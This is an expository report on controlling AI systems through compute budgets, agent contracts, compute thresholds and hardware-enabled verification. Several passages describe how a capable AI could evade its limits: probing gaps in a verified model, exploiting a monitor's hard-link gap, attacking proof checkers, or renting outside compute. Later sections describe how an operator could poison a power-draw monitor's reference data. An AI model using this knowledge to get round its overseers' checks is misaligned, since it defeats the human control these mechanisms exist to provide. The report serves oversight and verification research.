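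How well this reply works depends on the system. For a drone, engineers can assume winds stronger than any on record and prove that it stays inside a fence under all of them. For an AI system that advises a government, a model broad enough to include every way people might react would include disasters after almost any advice, so the verifier would reject almost all of it. A narrower model would bring back the risk of leaving something out. Limits on tools, files and tokens avoid this problem because they concern events inside a computer, but for the same reason they don't rule out harm from a permitted action.

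### Systems that search for the gap

Omohundro warns that an intelligent system will try to work around its limits, and this affects the calculation with *ε* and *δ*. For a machine without goals, *δ* is the probability that the model happens to be wrong in a way that matters during normal operation. Cosmic rays, for example, flip bits of memory at random. A capable system that is trying to escape will search for runs that are in *R* but not in *M*, and may steer towards one that would otherwise never occur, so a gap that would have caused an accident once in a thousand years could cause one in the first week.

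In ordinary work, for example, Tether's hard-link gap would probably have done little damage, but in the attack tests the agent was instructed to get around the monitor and so had a reason to try unusual commands. A company that estimated *δ* from ordinary runs would have set it far too low.

An AI system could also target the proof checker, where a bug could let it submit a false proof of anything. The checker is the easiest part to defend, because it can be a few hundred lines long and developers can run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. They can't do the same for the description of a processor, because several teams may all leave out an effect that none of them knows about.

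Proof still makes an attacker's task much harder. A system confined by unverified software can look for ordinary programming errors, and Claude found hundreds of those in well-tested libraries. If the software is verified, the system has to find an error in the specification, the model or the hardware. Omohundro also wanted such systems to have goals that favour obeying the limits, but nobody can yet prove that a neural network has them. The proof therefore gives the most assurance about systems that aren't trying to escape, or aren't capable enough to find gaps in the model.

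## Compute budgets and how much capability they remove

Omohundro's compute limits are one way to keep a system from becoming capable enough to find the gaps in a proof's model. They are also much easier to write than most action limits. The report-writing agent's limit of 200,000 tokens takes one line, but it is harder to work out what that limit stops the agent from doing.

### Stopping a program without predicting it

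In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program *H* could do this. Then a second program, *D*, could run *H* on *D*'s own code, run forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stop if *H* outputs "runs forever". Either way *H* is wrong, so *H* can't exist. For the same reason, no tool can always work out from an agent's code how much computing the agent will use.

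A budget doesn't require this prediction. The software that runs the program can keep a count:

```
used = 0
while the program has a next step:
    if used + cost(step) > budget: stop
    run the step
    used = used + cost(step)
```

With a budget of *N* units, this loop ends after at most *N* steps if every step uses at least one unit, even if the program would otherwise run forever. Such a budget is a safety property that a monitor can enforce.

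This method is called metering. The alternative is a static bound, a maximum worked out from the program before it runs. Linux uses static checks for eBPF programs, small programs that users can load into its kernel, and rejects a program unless its checker can show that it will finish. The blockchain Ethereum uses metering. Each instruction uses a set amount of a unit called gas, and when a program has used up the gas its sender paid for, the network stops it and undoes its changes.

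Static bounds fail on programs the checker can't analyse, and they are often loose. A single call to a language model is easy to bound, because the software knows the input length and can cap the output length. The number of calls is harder to bound. If the report-writing agent may make 40 calls of up to 30,000 tokens each, its static bound is 1.2 million tokens, six times its budget, even if a typical report takes 150,000. A meter lets the agent start and stops only the unusual run that exceeds the budget. But it may stop that run halfway through a report, whereas a static bound gives a warning before any work begins. Developers can limit the disruption by reserving enough tokens for the agent to save its work and finish in an orderly way.

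### Agent Contracts

In late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) use this case in *Agent Contracts* to argue for formally defined budgets. All eight agent frameworks they compared had limits on time and the number of rounds, and at least partial limits on tokens. None had a rule for what happens to a budget when one agent hands work to another.

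A contract in their sense has seven parts:

$$C=(I,O,S,R,T,\Phi,\Psi)$$

| Part | Meaning | For the report-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Inputs the agent accepts | The company's files for the week |
| *O* | Required output and its minimum quality | A report in the standard format |
| *S* | Skills and tools it may use | Read, write, send |
| *R* | Budget for each resource | 200,000 tokens, 40 calls, $5 |
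| *T* | Starting time and longest duration | Monday 8:00, two hours |
| Φ | Conditions for success, with weights | Every department covered, totals correct |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract regardless | Cancellation, unrecoverable error, no budget left |

If *c*ᵢ(*t*) is the amount of resource *i* that the agent has used by time *t*, and *b*ᵢ is its budget for that resource, the agent must satisfy

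$$\forall i:\quad c_i(t)\le b_i$$

The contract needs several budgets because each one leaves some resource use uncounted. For example, a ten-token command can start a day-long computation on another machine, which a budget for money or processor time would count but a token budget would not.

An active contract ends in one of four ways: success, a broken limit, expiry or cancellation. The definitions conflict when an agent uses exactly its budget, because the condition above permits this but the rule for broken limits applies as soon as *c*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ. The conflict matters little for tokens, but it would matter more for a budget of one payment, since making the permitted payment would break the contract.

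A budget has to be enforced, because an agent that is told its limit may still exceed it. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded a token limit stated in the prompt when the limit was tight. They tell agents their budgets so that the agents can plan, but separate software tracks usage and enforces the limit. Besanson points out that a finite penalty for exceeding the budget can't in general replace a hard stop, because an agent will exceed the budget if it gains more from the extra computing than it loses through the penalty.

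### Dividing 100,000 tokens

The company's original rule had a loophole, since the agent could start a second agent with a fresh budget. Ye and Tan close it with a conservation rule. For every resource, the total used by all the agents must stay within the budget of the whole system, *B*:

$$\sum_{j} c_j\le B$$

To guarantee this, the software has to refuse some requests before any agent has exceeded its budget. Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens to review a year of invoices. It keeps 10,000 to combine the results and requests helper agents.

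| Event | Parent's reserve | Helpers' budgets or use | Left to allocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Helper A gets 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Helper B gets 30,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| Helper C requests 30,000; refused | 10,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| A finishes after using 25,000 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 35,000 |
| C requests 30,000 again; granted | 10,000 | 85,000 | 5,000 |

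When C first asks, A and B have used almost nothing, so a meter that counted only actual use would let C start. If all three then used their full budgets and the parent used its reserve, the total would be 110,000. The software must therefore count the compute it has allocated as well as what the agents have used. It could also have offered C the remaining 20,000.

A helper may divide its own budget in the same way. Each helper's total, including everything its own helpers use, stays within what it received, so the original 100,000 covers the whole tree of agents, however deep. This depends on every new agent getting its budget from the same software. If an agent can call an outside AI service under another account, the budget does not count the computation that service does.

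Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide a token budget among helpers: equally, in proportion to expected difficulty, or by negotiation under a maximum. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. These choices affect how often one helper runs out while another has tokens to spare, but not whether the total limit holds.

### What the four experiments measured

Ye and Tan tested their contracts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's cheaper models. The contracts had the largest effect on 70 programming problems, for which one agent wrote code while another tested it and asked for revisions. The contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem, compared with six rounds and no token limit without it. Average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower.

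The token budget itself can't have caused this saving. A single run at 50,000 tokens would have pushed the variance of the contracted runs above 30 million, and Ye and Tan report 10.1 million, so no run reached the cap. The saving must have come from the other differences, mainly fewer rounds and the prompts that showed agents how much they had left. The contracted agents also solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but an experiment with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points.

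The conservation rule was tested on a chain of three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. The software never allocated more than the total budget, but in one trial an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The test therefore shows that the software divides budgets correctly, which is simple arithmetic, but not that every agent stays within its share. Quality varied much less with contracts, though most of that difference came from one very poor run without a contract.

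In a third experiment, the agents attempted 50 logic puzzles. They solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. This gap may not directly measure how much capability a budget removes, because 26% of the fast runs timed out, compared with 10% of the slow ones. If every timeout counted as a failure, the agents solved about 95% of the puzzles they finished in either mode, and the gap came more from the time limit than from a lack of reasoning.

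In the last experiment, agents wrote public messages for 24 emergencies. Contracts reduced token use by 23% with no clear change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it.

These experiments support using budgets to limit loops and waste. None of the agents had a reason to evade its budget, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that tries to get more computing than its budget allows.

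### The call that is already running

The agent that used 56,000 tokens shows a weakness in checking token use only between calls. Ye and Tan explain that software usually learns how many tokens a call used only after the call returns, and by then it can only refuse further calls.

Suppose an agent has used 30,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget, so it passes the check before its next call. It then sends the model 6,000 tokens and receives 20,000 in reply, bringing the total to 56,000. If the budget is *b* and one call can use at most *m* tokens, checking between calls guarantees only that the total stays below *b* + *m*. If *n* helpers share the budget and make calls at the same time, the total can approach *b* + *nm*.

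The remedy is to reserve the tokens first. Let *u* be the tokens already used, *r* the tokens reserved for calls in progress, *x* the length of the new input and *y* the maximum length of the output. The software starts the call only if

$$u+r+x+y\le b$$

When the call ends, the software replaces the reservation with the number of tokens actually used and releases the rest. In the example, 30,000 + 6,000 + 20,000 is more than 40,000, so the software refuses the call or lowers the maximum output to 4,000. Reservation combines a static bound on each call with a meter on the whole run. Since no call can use more than its reservation, *u* + *r* never exceeds *b*, which can be proved by the same kind of induction used to show that the payroll was safe.

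Reservation works only if the model provider enforces *y* and counts any hidden reasoning toward it. Ye and Tan list reservation with guaranteed limits among the features providers still need to add, but didn't test it. Reservation also wastes capacity. If most calls use 2,000 tokens but each must reserve 20,000, a budget of 100,000 allows only five calls at a time, though fifty would usually fit. A company that can tolerate small overruns may prefer a soft limit. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, slowing the agent down after an overrun reduced further overruns of a soft limit by 89.5%, compared with a policy engine alone.

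### What training and inference compute each buy

The company can now limit its agent to 200,000 tokens, but a better model would do more with as many tokens. Developers can limit the compute used to train a model, the compute used to run it, or both. The evidence linking training compute to capability is different from the evidence for compute used to run the model.

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, pretraining loss measures how well the resulting model can compress the information in text, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and training strengthens whatever worked. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*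 (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to scale up pretraining, and it scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, as one would expect if more training compute produces a better model. But o1 and o3 scored higher still with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. They had much more reinforcement learning, and they write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so the table can't separate the effect of extra training from that of extra inference. It does show that a limit on pretraining alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

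Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. A limit on all training compute, which is what most legal definitions count, avoids that shift but gives developers a reason to use more compute at inference.

Inference compute helps partly because a model can try again. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and something can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success after *n* attempts is

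$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of 2% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. These extra attempts are useful when a proof checker or test suite can reliably identify a correct answer. They help much less with a business plan, because nobody can tell which of a hundred versions is right.

Models can also learn to use a longer run well. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes systems that improve with more compute only up to the most they used per task in training from systems that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the second ability compute extrapolation. It is newer, and it makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder because a developer's tests may stop well below the budget a user can afford. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score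 on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The growth rate changed in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers began to put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, though the timing alone can't show which of the two was responsible.

Changing a system's inference budget doesn't always change its performance much. Ye and Tan cite one method that cut token use by 68% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, and an experiment in which simply allowing agents more tool calls didn't improve their results. A moderate cap may therefore remove mostly wasted computation, but a severe one prevents a system from completing tasks that need many steps or attempts.

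*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once may take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If the company's weekly report takes 4 × 10^16 operations, a hundred times as much inference would take 4 × 10^18, or one part in 25 million of a 10^26 training run. A business that serves millions of customers can't afford to multiply the cost of every answer by a hundred, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer can afford it for that one.

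### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gain as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. It places models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never evaluated on the same benchmarks.

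If the gain is *g* per year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years achieves what once took

$$C_{\text{eff}}(t)=C\,g^{\,t}$$

With *g* = 6, a run of 10^25 operations is equivalent after one year to a run of 6 × 10^25 at the start, and after two years to one of 3.6 × 10^26. A cap of 10^25 would therefore permit models after two years that a cap of 10^26 would have forbidden at the start. To keep capability at its original level, a regulator would have to lower the cap by a factor of 36, to about 2.8 × 10^23.

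The result depends heavily on *g*, and researchers disagree about it:

| Yearly gain | What 10^25 operations are worth after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant | Time for a tenfold loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 20× | 4 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 9 months |

The lowest row of gains is close to several earlier estimates, in which the compute required halved every six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these estimates agree by coincidence, since two concern training and one concerns inference, and that both training estimates are misleading. The twentyfold figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability.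 That rate is the relevant one for a cap meant to keep a known danger out of reach. Its 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 200-fold a year, so over two years the cap might loosen by anywhere from 4-fold to 40,000-fold.

At very small scale, the gains look slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods.

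Scale may also explain part of the difference. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A low cap would keep developers from using such improvements fully, so the cap would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests. Small models have also gained from imitating large ones, and a cap that applied to everyone would leave no larger models to imitate.

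Limits measured in units other than training operations also loosen over time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a fixed amount of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A token limit likewise allows more work when a better model produces the tokens. Under Omohundro's plan, a limited system would also help design its successor, and any more efficient algorithms it found would loosen the successor's limits. Each cap therefore needs a set date for someone to recalculate it.

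### Anthropic's disclosure and the legal thresholds

Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, but Kaplan said in his December 2026 article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit its own pace.

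backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. The total includes reinforcement learning, so the models weren't simply moving their compute to a stage that nobody counted. If frontier models need less compute than people assumed, a smaller and less visible cluster could train one.

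In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. Even if later methods were three times as efficient, reproducing that model would still take about 10^26. The disclosure shows that a model can be very capable below 10^26 operations, but a cap at that level might have blocked the strongest models.

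Several laws set thresholds based on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs for frontier models at 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold for reporting requirements until President Trump revoked it in 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has additional obligations.

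Unlike a cap, these thresholds let a developer that crosses them continue training, but it takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting to the authorities. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models without crossing a threshold, and so without taking on those duties. Under a cap, the same efficiency gains would let developers build more capable models than the cap was meant to allow.

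Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The concern at the time was that too many models would exceed it. Forecasts like this one extrapolate the growth of training runs, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the count will leave out some capable models.

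Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change would affect it more than most. McCandlish wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and the speed of AI research as well as the size of one run. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

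Lower thresholds still wouldn't cover inference. Ansari finds that the EU, US and British regimes impose no duties based on inference compute, and cites four ways to reach high capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a smaller model, and using more compute at inference. Whether the first three stay below the threshold depends on how the law counts compute that someone else has already used, while the fourth needs no further training.

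### What a compute limit still bounds

The strongest practical argument for compute limits is that software can count tokens and operations without understanding what the system is doing. The count works the same way whether an agent is honest or deceptive, although proving it to an outsider requires additional mechanisms. Metering also puts firm bounds on some things that matter for safety.

A compute budget limits how many copies of a model can run at once. At 50 tokens per second, each copy of a model with 100 billion parameters needs 10^13 operations per second, so a computer limited to 10^16 operations per second can run at most 1,000 copies at that speed. If the system can run a model a tenth of the size instead, the limit rises to 10,000 copies, each probably less capable.

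A daily limit also bounds speed. At 50 tokens per second, one copy would reach a daily limit of 200,000 tokens in about 67 minutes. That is roughly 150,000 words, which would take a person ten hours to read. Without the limit, the same copy could write more than four million tokens a day, too many for anyone to keep up with.

Third, a compute budget limits search. The report-writing agent's budget of 4 × 10^16 operations is about 2^55, so even if each operation tested one possibility, the agent couldn't try every value of a secret longer than 55 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work. This limit applies only to exhaustive search, and a capable system may find a shortcut that avoids most of the search.

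The formula for repeated attempts applies to attacks as well as to useful work. Suppose an agent succeeds at its task in 2% of attempts and finds a gap in its monitor in 0.1% of attempts. With 10,000 attempts at each, it will almost certainly do both. With 100 attempts at each, it still has an 87% chance of completing the task but only a 9.5% chance of finding a gap. Tightening a budget removes the rarest successes first, and these should include escapes if the monitor is well built. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and an agent that learns from each refusal will succeed more often.

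Caps on research compute might slow down progress itself. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45}$$

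where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on research into new capabilities. In their example of a company's current use, the share is 64%. By Tadepalli's formula, a cut from 64% to 15% with the same labour would reduce the rate of progress to about 52% of its former level. If AI systems then multiplied the labour by ten, progress would run at 1.8 times the original rate despite the cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposal would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They consider that insufficient by itself and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

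All these bounds apply only to computing that is counted. An agent that can spend money could rent a server, and one that can run commands could install a second model there. Omohundro's list therefore includes a limit on hardware as well as one on resources. A small budget also doesn't prevent actions that need little computing, such as mailing the payroll, which would take less than 1% of the agent's weekly tokens.

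## Showing outsiders that compute limits are kept

The company that runs the report-writing agent also runs the meter that counts the agent's tokens, so a regulator who distrusts the company has no reason to believe the count. Two rival countries would face the same problem if they agreed not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations. Each would want evidence that doesn't depend on the other's word, but neither would want to hand over its models or its customers' data as proof.

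One party, which researchers call the prover, declares what its chips are doing, for example "10,000 chips, all answering customers' requests". Another party, the verifier, has to check that the declaration is true and that nothing else is running.

The second check has to be nearly complete. At 10^15 operations per second each, 10,000 chips can perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the verifier accounts for 90% of that, the other 10% is still enough for a secret training run of 7.8 × 10^24 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements that would forbid training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the secret run would break the strictest of them.

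Koopmanschap and Barten split the verifier's work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips.

### Chips that stop by default

One way to keep monitored chips within the rules is to build the limits into the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several ways to do this. A program could have an expiry date, which the chip would check against its own clock. A chip could use a positioning module and work only inside a permitted area. Or it could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that whoever issues them could slow it down or shut it off. They compare the token scheme to breeding dangerous bacteria to depend on a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory.

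Tegmark and Omohundro credit the token idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who described it in *Crypto-fed Computation* in 2022. One of his designs relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check:

1. The chip and a separate controller each hold a secret key that nobody can read out. During set-up they exchange public keys.
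2. The chip sends the controller a signed request to run *N* more operations.
3. The controller returns a signed permission, or nothing.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs the *N* operations. Without a new permission, it then drops to a small fraction of its speed, or to zero.

The chips run on a metered budget that only an outsider can top up. The outsider can also see from the requests how much computing the chips are doing, but not what it is for. Cutting the cable to the controller stops the chips, whereas cutting the cable to an ordinary off switch would leave them running.

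The switch stops the chips only once they have used up the permissions they already hold. A chip that runs 10^15 operations per second and has permission for 3.6 × 10^18 can continue for an hour after new permissions stop arriving. Aguirre notes that a chip could request more than it needs and save the surplus, though he thinks designers could prevent this.

Another of his designs needs less machinery. The manufacturer chooses a text *s* and secret keys *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, and stores in the chip only *s* and the values

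$$h_i=\mathrm{SHA256}(s,k_i)$$

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from its fingerprint, so the chip can check whether a key is valid but can't produce one. Each key works only once and unlocks a set number of operations, so the chip also has a fixed limit on how much it can ever compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a more detailed design by the researcher James Petrie. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block independently checks licences and controls an essential piece of logic. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who disturb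 the chip's voltage or read its secrets from its power use.

For location, Ansari favours timing over satellite positioning, which is easier to fake. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of

$$d\le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply in 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. One estimate puts the cost of such a system, with several dozen servers, below $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can send the reply from another machine, so this method also depends on protecting the chip from its owner.

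### A second processor in a sealed case

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system, flexHEG for short, that combines such limits with physical protection. ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, commissioned the report. A flexHEG device adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor monitors how the chip is used, checks that use against a set of rules, and can stop the chip. The enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

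The enclosure has to be stronger to support promises about future use than claims about past use. For claims about past use, it only has to show signs of tampering, which deters an owner who wants to cheat secretly. But an owner who later decides to break a promise openly won't care about leaving evidence, so the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before the owner can get past the rules.

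In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports. Processors on many chips could together count the operations in a training run and tell the verifier only that the total stayed below the limit. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding the system:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
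|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and can't protect existing chips |
| Attach it to existing hardware | Outside companies may be able to do it | An attacker can more easily separate it from the chip |
| Change the firmware, the chip's low-level code | Quick, and many chips accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature | Depends on the chip's existing physical security |
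| Change ordinary software | Quick | The owner can easily modify or replace it |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the system to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the process would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. The delay is a strong reason to consider attached hardware, and they single out the network card as a part that outside companies might replace.

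Even a fast programme would take years to deliver a product. IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype, which industry would then adapt for manufacture.

### What exists today

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are some of the main ones:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, on-site inspections, rough monitoring of power use |
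| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counts of operations, proof of training, off switches in hardware |
| Only a concept | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed |

The H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking a hostile owner. A proper meter might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

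A domestic regulator with cooperative cloud providers could thus start with existing tools, while rival states would depend mostly on the tools that are furthest from completion. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reaches a similar result for inference. It finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing how people run trained models have a commercial basis today, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

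Verification may not need tamper-proof chips, though. A state laboratory can cut open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. Ansari therefore suggests the standard that nuclear inspectors use, that tampering should leave evidence. The more serious threat from a state is a back door that it adds during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it.

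### Attestation and its limits

Companies already sell hardware that supports attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which code it is running. On an H100 it works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses secret keys into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware with a valid signature.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
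4. The chip signs a report that contains the random number and a hash of its code.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code.

The report identifies the program but does not show what the program does. An ordinary training program can train either a small, permitted model or a large, forbidden one, so the approved code would also have to record its data and settings or count its operations.

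A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips, and a verifier can learn little about the rest from one chip's report. The verifier needs reports from all of them and protection for the data that passes between them. Ansari, citing a 2025 source, writes that attestation on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would support this. Until attestation works across whole clusters, Ansari considers it better suited to small tasks, such as confirming that a developer ran a particular safety test on one chip.

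Attestation was also designed for a different threat. Cloud companies use it to protect customers from one another and from the cloud company's own software, and its makers generally don't claim that it resists sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat owns the building and the chips, so it could attempt such attacks. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier technology of this kind, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

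Developers can also support a declaration by saving copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that it leads to the next copy. This is good evidence that the declared run took place, but it doesn't show what else the chips did.

### Measuring a chip from outside

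A verifier can measure the operator's hardware from outside instead of relying on it. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* on a single NVIDIA H200 chip, recording 23.4 hours of current with a probe on its auxiliary power supply.

The declared work was idling and answering requests with a small language model, which first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes the reply token by token (decode). The forbidden work was training, which Kimpson disguised in five ways. One alternated training with declared work. Another, co-location, ran them at the same time as two processes. The other three altered the timing or power use of the training itself.

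Kimpson's software divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 numbers that capture the pattern of the current but not its overall strength. It learns from declared work alone and gives each window *x* a score *s*(*x*), which is higher the less the window resembles that work. A second set of declared recordings, *D*, fixes the threshold τ at the score that 95% of its windows don't exceed:

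$$\tau=Q_{0.95}\{s(x):x\in D\},\qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x)>\tau$$

Since the software never learns from examples of training, the verifier doesn't have to guess in advance how an operator might disguise it.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training under all five disguises. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

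The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, which makes the false-alarm figure less informative. The monitor raised no alarm in the remaining 28 minutes of declared inference, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 per hour in a cluster of 10,000 chips, far too many to investigate. The 188 episodes tested only one disguise. Kimpson tested co-location on separate recordings, where the software flagged every window.

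The method's worst weakness is the reference, the declared recordings from which the software learns and sets its threshold, because the verifier has to make them on the operator's own chip. Kimpson's threshold set has 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. If the operator secretly trains a model for 90 seconds during that time, 18 training windows are added to the set and make up slightly over 5% of it. The 95% threshold then lies among the scores of the training windows, and detection of the hardest disguise, co-location with no pauses, falls to zero. The higher threshold also flags less declared work, so the monitor gives no sign that it has failed.

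An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the training recordings but kept it in the threshold set. Idling then looked unfamiliar to the software, and this raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. When a type of declared work was missing from both sets, the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly while that work ran, so the verifier would at least notice the problem.

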